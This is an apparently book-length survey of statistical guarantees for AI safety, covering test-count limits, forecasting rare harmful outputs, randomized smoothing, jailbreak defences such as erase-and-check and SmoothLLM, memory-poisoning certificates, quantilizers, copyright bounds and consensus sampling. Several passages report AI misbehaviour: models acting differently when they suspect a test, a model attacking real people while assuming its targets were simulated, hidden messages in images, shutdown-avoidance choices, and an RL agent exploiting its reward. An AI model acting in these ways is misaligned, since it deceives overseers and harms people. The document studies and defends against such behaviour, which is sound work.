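Regulators still certified software under the aviation standard of the time, which relied on good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. The billion-hour target, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority approved the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify that software.

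In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier argument and found that it still held, with one important change. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, so the number of trials mattered less. Engineers had more reason to worry about whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the software that marked each result right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a claim others had attributed to them, that testing can never support a failure rate below some fixed number, such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. If the evidence falls short of the target, they argued, society can openly accept a higher risk as a political decision.

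### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have an easier target because people can compare them with human drivers. Road crashes in America kill about one person per 100 million miles driven. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death in roughly three million hours, about 300 times the rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure.

According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that even for this target, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles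 an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The most that any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles.

Testing can establish much sooner whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. RAND put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is lower. A fleet could also show this without a perfect record. If it drove 100 million miles and 30 people were hurt, its owner could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was at most about 41, well below 77. The comparison is fair only if the fleet drives on similar roads and its owner counts injuries in the same way as the police. A low injury rate is also weak evidence of a low death rate, since a car could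 be better than people at avoiding minor collisions but worse in the rare situations that cause deaths.

The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out this assumption but still thinks it is right that proving safety by mileage alone takes a long time. A developer who updates the software every month, or moves the fleet to a snowier city, needs a further argument for counting miles driven before the change.

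Somebody must therefore decide whether to allow the cars on the road before the evidence is complete. According to RAND, more driving may help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but crashes by an immature system could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer might test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If the model answers 900 queries once each and every answer is harmless, the 3/n rule shows only that its failure rate is below about one in 300.

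A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. The estimate comes either from sampling many answers or from calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. The riskiest queries matter most, and the highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

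The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = e^(−12), or about six in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = e^(−9), or about one in 8,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking in magnitude by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have an exponent of about −5 and succeed about once in 160 attempts.

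Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. In separate experiments, they forecast the risk from the single riskiest query, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries. Those forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were accurate too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently when carrying out a task.

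Small risks can add up over many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, at least one will almost certainly produce it.

The method gives useful warnings, but its results are forecasts, not safety certificates. They carry no confidence level, and an error by a factor of ten is large when the limit is supposed to be firm. The method also extrapolates along a straight line, which Jones and colleagues checked only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test. Butler and Finelli objected to the same step in models of debugging, because a trend that holds where failures are common enough to count may not continue where they are too rare to observe. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers change their queries when they learn what works.

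### When a model suspects a test

Given the same inputs, a flight computer behaves the same way in a test as in the air, whereas a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested and take them into account. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model in 96 per cent of runs considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

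A model's ability to suspect that it is being tested weakens any upper limit on its failure rate that is based on test runs. Suppose a model passes 3,000 runs without a failure, but in 96 per cent of them it considered that it might be in a test. Only the other 120 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and for those the 3/n rule gives a limit of one in 40 instead of one in 1,000. Methods that calibrate an agent's limits on logged episodes have the same problem if the model can tell those episodes from later ones.

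A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would, but in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the reviewing system judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

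The opposite mistake also happens. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

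### Grades in words

Anthropic's published risk assessments grade risk in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies, across most situations. This conclusion rests on four arguments, each of which alone supports only a grade of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger grade makes sense if they fail independently, an assumption that failed for separately written programs. Because the grades aren't numerical, a reader can't work out how much independence the conclusion requires. In November, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as "low".

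There is a good case for using words instead of numbers, because a figure such as one in 10,000 would suggest a measurement that nobody has made. Some safety engineers reject numerical claims about design faults for this reason. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a number at least lets people see how weak the evidence is. Methods for quantifying AI risk are still immature. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials to agree on research priorities, lists quantitative risk assessment as an important open area of research.

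Differential privacy avoids most of these difficulties because its designers choose the noise. Confirming the 2020 census's δ of one in ten billion by testing would take about 30 billion clean trials, but the Census Bureau could calculate δ from the known distribution of the noise, without sampling attacks. *Design for Validation* recommends the same approach for aircraft, which is to design a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on anything engineers can't measure accurately.

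## Randomized smoothing: the mathematics of differential privacy used to certify image classifiers

In 2018, researchers at Columbia University applied differential privacy to a different safety problem, protecting image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture.

These networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The alteration may be invisible to people, or it may be a small sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a yield sign.

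### Pixels as records

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most a chosen size. The usual measure of distance is the 2-norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1).

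The PixelDP system adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network. The rest of the network then computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label. That computation is post-processing, so the guarantee holds without any analysis of it. Earlier certified defences depended on a network's internal details and worked only for small networks.

PixelDP repeats this with fresh noise and averages the scores. In a privacy application the repetition would use up the budget, but here nobody is trying to hide the image. If an attacker replaces image x with a neighbour x′, the average score of every label obeys

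score at x ≤ e^ε × score at x′ + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

leading score > e^(2ε) × runner-up's score + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0, and the averages are 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "yield sign". The worst attack could lower the first to 0.49 and raise the second to 0.33, so the prediction would still be "stop sign". If the averages were 0.7 and 0.3, the limits would be 0.42 and 0.49, and PixelDP could not certify the prediction.

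Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For 60 per cent of test images, the system gave the right label and certified it against every change with a 2-norm of up to 0.1. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5 to 69 per cent.

### The certified radius

A year later, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger guarantee by leaving differential privacy out of the proof. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up, no change smaller than

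R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. For the same noise and probabilities, the PixelDP condition certifies a radius of only about 0.2, even with the best choice of ε and δ.

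The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that would label 90 per cent of the noisy copies "stop sign". That classifier separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Since 90 per cent of the bell curve lies on the "stop sign" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64. A smaller change leaves more than half of the curve on the "stop sign" side. A larger one would fool this classifier, so 0.64 is the largest radius anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone.

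For a real network, p_A must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the certified radius was too large. This is a much easier testing problem than certifying an aircraft, because the noise distribution is known exactly and each trial takes about a millisecond. But the number of trials still limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample shows only that p_A is at least 0.99993.

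The small chances of error also add up, so someone who certifies a million images this way could issue up to 1,000 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. The paper instead develops networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, so their certificates involve no sampling.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

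Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images. At radius 3.0 they reached 12 per cent, but this required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 44 per cent.

Later work improved these figures by removing most of the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, to clean each image before passing it to a standard classifier. The guarantee still holds because the proof allows any classifier, including one that starts by cleaning its input.

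Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) appear to have the highest ImageNet figures published in 2025 and 2026, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They trained the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned especially badly. Certified accuracy was 74 per cent at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at 1.0 and 29 per cent at 3.0, but they tested only 100 images, so the 74 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, tested 500 images and reported 64 per cent at radius 0.5 and 51 per cent at 1.0. Their method took less than two minutes per image, compared with 52 minutes for a rival with almost the same accuracy at radius 0.5.

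In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) cut the time to about 11 seconds by replacing the repeated runs of the network with a formula that treats the network as roughly linear near the image. They certified 58 per cent at radius 0.5. They describe the guarantee as formal, but its confidence level covers only sampling from the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. The certificate is therefore weaker than one from ordinary smoothing.

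Another improvement is to choose the noise level separately for each image, because a single level can't work well at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) takes this approach. An attacker might then change the noise level by altering the image, so the method also uses smoothing to certify the choice of level. The paper reports a 17.1 per cent gain on ImageNet at radius 1.0.

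Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) returned to differential privacy for its composition rules in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Their system cleans an image in many steps, using the original along the way, while a privacy filter tracks how much of its privacy budget it has used. Once the budget runs out, the system can't use the original again. This helped at high noise levels, but at the lowest level they tested, cleaning the image in a single step certified slightly more images. They acknowledge that smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and makes classifiers less accurate.

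### What the radius covers

Much of the structure of differential privacy carries over to smoothing. Whoever runs the classifier adds the noise, as the curator does in differential privacy, and the attacker must not be able to predict it. Within the radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. Like ε, the noise level σ controls a tradeoff, in which more noise gives more protection but less accuracy.

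But the guarantee doesn't cover many of the attacks people worry about. An attacker might put a sticker on a sign that fills 50 by 50 pixels of the photograph. If the sticker changes each colour value there by half the full range, the 2-norm of the change is about 43, far beyond any radius in these experiments. A 2025 position paper is titled *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*.

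Very faint changes can also exceed the radius if they cover the whole image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by one brightness level out of 255 would be invisible, but the change would have a 2-norm of √150,528/255, or about 1.5. Changing each by eight levels would give about 12. Some attacks are limited by their ∞-norm, the largest change to any one value. For these, the change per value that a fixed 2-norm radius allows is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. Lecuyer and colleagues got weak results against such attacks, and Avrim Blum and three co-authors argued in 2020 that smoothing might be unable to certify large images in this norm. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger 2-norm radius and offsets part of the loss.

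A certificate also guarantees only that the label won't change. If a network labels 99 per cent of noisy copies of a stop sign "yield sign", that wrong answer gets a large certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the experimenters know the right labels for the test images. Those labels aren't available for the images a car takes on the road, so the operator has to assume that new images resemble the test set, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible dataset.

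### Erase-and-check

Language models have a similar weakness. An attacker can get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse by adding a string of apparent gibberish. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) report in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that such attacks reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on harmful requests to as little as 16 per cent with 20 added tokens (words or parts of words).

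A defence called erase-and-check uses no noise. It relies on a safety filter, a second model that labels requests harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the defence deletes the last token of a request, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the request if the filter labels any of them harmful. Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a request for bomb-making instructions. Deleting the last 15 tokens recovers the plain request, so if the filter labels that harmful, the defence rejects the disguised request too.

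The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful requests, which can be measured without simulating an attack. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92 per cent of harmful requests. A smaller model trained for the task caught all 120 in its test, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with missing up to 2.5 per cent of similar requests. With Llama 2 and d = 20, the defence passed 97 per cent of safe requests.

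The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a request that is 100 tokens long after the attack, with d = 20, the number of versions to check is roughly as follows:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| All at the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7 × 10^20 |

When Kumar and colleagues tested the smaller filter on scattered tokens, checking a request took 0.3 seconds with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six. Each extra version also gives the filter another chance to reject a safe request by mistake. Checking a random 30 per cent of the versions still caught more than 90 per cent of one kind of attack, but it gave no certificate.

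Even with the full computation, the certificate covers only attacks that add at most d tokens and leave the original request intact. It does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, spreads it over several messages, or adds 21 tokens when d is 20.

### Noise in prompts and in an agent's memory

Other researchers have tried to apply smoothing directly to text. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way colour values can, so one method hides random words instead. *CluCERT* (2025) argues that this destroys grammar and meaning, and that the resulting certificates don't work against attacks that reword a text without changing its meaning.

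*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which randomly changes several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded. SmoothLLM then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that such an attack will probably fail. Both certificates depend on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker can influence. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* also treats attacks spread over several turns of a conversation as a separate threat, and cites findings that psychological manipulation across turns can raise success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

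*SMSR* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that keep a memory between sessions. An attacker can plant a false note in one session, and the agent may retrieve it later while helping someone else. The defence bases its certificate on random selections of the stored notes. These notes are closer than pixels to the original setting of differential privacy, because they are records in a database.

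In a simple version of this method, the agent has 50 notes that might be relevant. It answers using five chosen at random, repeats this many times, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker controls two of the notes, about 81 per cent of the selections contain neither, so the attacker can influence at most about 19 per cent of the answers. If there are two possible answers and one wins more than 69 per cent of the time, nothing the attacker writes in those two notes could have reversed the result.

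The certificate holds only while the attacker controls no more notes than the certificate allows for. The agent in *SMSR* writes a new note after every interaction, so an attacker who interacts with it repeatedly could exceed that number unless the operator separately limits the attacker's notes. The certificate also covers only the answer to a single query, while an agent may take many actions after reading a false note.

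## Limits relative to a trusted baseline: quantilizers, copyright guarantees and consensus sampling

Randomized smoothing limits how far an answer can change when an attacker alters the input. The inequality behind differential privacy can also compare two decision-makers that face the same input, an agent and a baseline whose behaviour people already accept:

Pr[agent's action ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[baseline's action ∈ S], for every set S of actions

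If S is the set of actions that cause a certain harm, the agent causes that harm at most e^ε times as often as the baseline. The limit holds for every set of actions, so nobody has to list the harmful ones in advance. Unlike differential privacy, this limit applies in only one direction, so the agent can entirely avoid actions that the baseline often takes.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent is dangerous because the score may leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by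 score and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Suppose an agent has to cut a company's computing bill. The baseline is the plans the company's engineers might choose, weighted by how often they would choose each one, and the score is the money saved. Deleting all the backups saves the most, but an engineer would do it only one time in a million. An agent that maximised the score would always do it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 drops the 90 per cent of plans that save the least, which makes each remaining plan ten times as likely. It therefore deletes the backups one time in 100,000.

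The general proof is just as short. A quantilizer takes any action a with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) is the baseline's probability. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline

So ln(1/q) plays the role of ε, and is about 2.3 for q = 0.1. No agent under the same cap can get a higher average score than the quantilizer. If no action may be more than ten times as likely as it is under the baseline, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which uses up all the probability on the top 10 per cent of the baseline distribution.

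The proof fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose 1 per cent of the engineers' plans have a hidden benefit of $1 million, 1 per cent have a hidden cost of $1 million, and the rest have neither. The hidden effects average out to zero. But the top 10 per cent might include all the harmful plans and none of the beneficial ones, in which case the quantilizer loses $100,000 on average. The theorem still limits the average loss if benefits are ignored, but a good average for the baseline no longer guarantees one for the quantilizer. Ryan Carey proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

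Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a score that an agent could exploit. In the pinball game, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. They did better by the designer's real standard than agents that maximised the score, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. In the pinball game, the only task of the three where the theorem applies, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem assumes access to the baseline itself, but Carey's quantilizers had only samples from it, 380 games for pinball.

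### Ten steps in a row

MIRI's summary also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, the guarantee allows ten independent choices in a row to make a harm up to 10^10 times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline causes that harm in one episode in a million, the limit on the agent's probability of causing it is 10^10 × 10^−6 = 10,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

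The worst case can happen. For example, an agent might set ten options on a server, each with ten values that the baseline picks equally often, where one combination of values leaves the server open to attackers. The baseline picks that combination once in ten billion times. If the score slightly favours the dangerous value of every option, a quantilizer that treats each option separately picks all ten dangerous values every time.

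The outlook is much better for a harm that a single step can cause. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it at each step, whatever happened before, the agent has at most a one-in-100,000 chance per step, or one in 10,000 over ten steps. The operator has to know which kind of harm to expect, and harms that build up from harmless-looking steps are harder to foresee.

Advanced composition, which lets privacy losses partly cancel over many queries, can't help here. Apart from ties at the cutoff, every action a quantilizer takes is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3 at every step. No step has a negative value to offset the others, so ten steps always add up to 23.

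One solution is to apply the quantilizer to whole episodes. An operator could draw ten complete plans from the baseline and carry out the one with the best score. A harmful plan can be carried out only if it is among the ten, so its probability is at most ten times the baseline's, however many steps it has. But this leaves the agent much less room to improve on the baseline. A total factor of 10 spread evenly over ten steps allows only about 1.26 per step. The agent must also know how the world will respond to each plan, but a real agent often can't choose its next step until it has read the reply to the last one.

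### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, applied the same inequality to copying. To win a copyright case in the US, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem both own a copyright in it. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw the protected work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, every protected work and every output y,

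Pr[model outputs y] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe model outputs y]

Here k is measured in bits, and ε = k × ln 2. If the safe model would produce a certain poem by accident with probability 10^−60, a model with k = 10 produces it with probability at most about 10^−57.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that the total is 1. Suppose the first model outputs a memorised song half the time, the second outputs a different song half the time, and otherwise they behave identically. Each song has probability zero under one of the models, so the combined model never produces either. The remaining probabilities add up to a half, so the combined model doubles them, which makes k = 1.

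This procedure adds no noise. Vyas and colleagues point out that the standard also protects less than differential privacy does. A model could store its whole training set in its parameters and still satisfy the definition, as long as its outputs stay within the limit. A few bits of a novel are too little to infringe copyright, although leaking a few bits about a patient may seriously breach their privacy.

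Aloni Cohen proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that near access-freeness does not prevent copying when someone uses a model repeatedly. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits, so that each possible answer has probability 1/1,024. A second model answers prompt 1 with the first ten bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the next ten, and so on. It raises the probability of each correct answer from 1/1,024 to 1, the largest increase that k = 10 allows. A user who knows nothing about the data can recover all of it by sending enough prompts. A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can give a single correct bit about 53.6 per cent of the time, and a user who asks for that bit 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time.

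The same arithmetic applies to the poem. A safety margin of 10^60 is about 200 bits, so at k = 10 it lasts for only 20 prompts. Near access-freeness limits each output separately and sets no total budget. Training with differential privacy avoids this problem because the guarantee covers the trained model, so every later prompt is post-processing and adds nothing to the total.

Cohen's other attack needs just one prompt, which describes a work's ideas without quoting it. Suppose one of the two half-models has memorised the work and always outputs it in response to that prompt, while the other would output it with a probability of one in a trillion. The lower of the two probabilities is then one in a trillion for the work and zero for everything else. Scaling these up to total 1 makes the combined model output the work every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues,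 because their first algorithm guarantees only some value of k for each prompt, and here k is about 40.

Cohen proposes a different definition, modelled on the "clean rooms" in which engineers rebuild a product without seeing the original. It protects users who would have been unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. Differentially private training meets this standard if no more than one item in the training data derives from any protected work. The risk of copying is then at most roughly e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of protected works and β is the user's risk in the clean room. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, β is multiplied by about 30 million. To keep this bound at 10 per cent, a user would need a β of about three in a billion, near the lower end of what Cohen thinks a conscientious person can achieve. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest, and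 accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

There is also a legal objection to using a baseline at all. In the version Cohen considers sharpest, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source.

### Consensus sampling

Scaling up a tiny overlap between models is dangerous, and the alternative is to give no answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses that alternative in a method for combining several models when nobody knows which of them are safe. The method targets harms that inspecting the output can't detect. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture so that no feasible inspection will find it, but the probabilities that different models assign to the picture may reveal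 it.

Suppose an operator has three models and assumes that at least two are safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Ask all three models how likely they were to produce that output.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.
4. If it is rejected, start again. After R rounds without an accepted output, abstain.

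If the three models assign an output probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 per cent, the algorithm accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83 per cent. If a corrupted model assigns its own output a probability of 90 per cent and the other two assign it one in a million, the algorithm accepts it with a probability of about one in 300,000.

To see why this works, take any output y. The chance of drawing it in a round is the average of all three probabilities, and multiplying by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the two lowest. That can't be more than the average for the two safe models, whichever they are. Adding up over all harmful outputs and allowing for R rounds gives

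risk of the combined system ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

where s is the number of models assumed safe. If the two safest models each cause harm one time in a million and R = 10, the combined system does so at most one time in 100,000, even if an attacker wrote the third model. Picking one of the three models at random would have let the attacker through a third of the time.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the two safe models overlap, which is measured by taking the lower of their probabilities for each output and adding these up. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 35 per cent at R = 10 and 0.5 per cent at R = 50, but raising R from 10 to 50 also multiplies the risk limit by five. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can offer a better tradeoff between abstention and risk.

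Their experiment used 30 image prompts and a model that hid a fake card number in each of its pictures. The algorithm returned none of these pictures at any setting, and the abstention rate fell from 37 per cent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12 per cent. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were copies of the same model and so overlapped completely.

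Separately developed language models overlap much less, especially in long answers. Suppose that at every word, two models each have a 10 per cent chance of choosing a word the other would never use, and otherwise agree. Over 100 words their overlap is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, so with R = 10 the algorithm would almost always abstain. The method works better for short, constrained answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

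*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and tries to identify and exclude unsafe models. Such a method needs some extra source of safety. Kalai and colleagues' results imply that without one, a system that always answers can't guarantee a factor below about 75,000 in the 100-word example if the third model is hostile. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies the idea to training data, taking the lower of two models' probabilities for each token. The method abstained when the two models' lists of likely tokens had nothing in common, which happened partly because commercial services remove unlikely tokens from the lists they return.

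The assumption that some of the models are safe is hardest to justify when the models share weaknesses. The same manipulative prompt often works on models from different companies, much as separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. To plant a hidden trigger, by contrast, an attacker would have to corrupt at least two of the three models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to be more useful against planted triggers than against manipulative prompts.

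The limit also applies to only one prompt at a time. A corrupted model can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, about 3.5 at R = 10. The card numbers in the experiment were 67 bits long, so in the worst case 20 answers could leak a complete card number.

### Staying close to an imitator

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model, which means training it to earn a high score, they commonly penalise it for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

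KL = Σ Pr[agent does a] × ln(Pr[agent does a] / Pr[baseline does a])

This is the average of the quantity that differential privacy calls privacy loss. Limiting the average is weaker than limiting every action, but the average still becomes infinite if the agent does anything the baseline would never do. With a budget of 10 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), an agent can do something in every episode that the baseline does once in 22,000 episodes.

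*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the base model, which learned by imitating human text, without staying close to human behaviour. Suppose the engineers never delete backups, but a model trained on their records gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000 because the records are too few to rule it out. An agent limited to ten times the imitator's probability may delete the backups once in 100 episodes. The same limit applied to the engineers' own probability, which is zero, would not allow any deletions.

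More data doesn't reliably solve this. Michael Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never yet happened, and then predicts that the human will do whatever earns the agent the highest score. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth (2^−20) of the weight of the first. An agent can wait for such an event and then follow the second explanation from then on. However long it does so, this adds only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total divergence from the imitator. The amount depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, however long the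 training record is.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher. Another copy of the model played the student, and the teacher earned points when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half marks. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The teacher used most of its budget to start the silence and almost none to continue it. Even at 10 nats it often fell silent, though it seems very unlikely that one real teacher in 22,000 would behave that way. GPT-3.5 judged the original model better than the trained one in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20. The damage was minor and the model was weak, but the agent exploited a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out.

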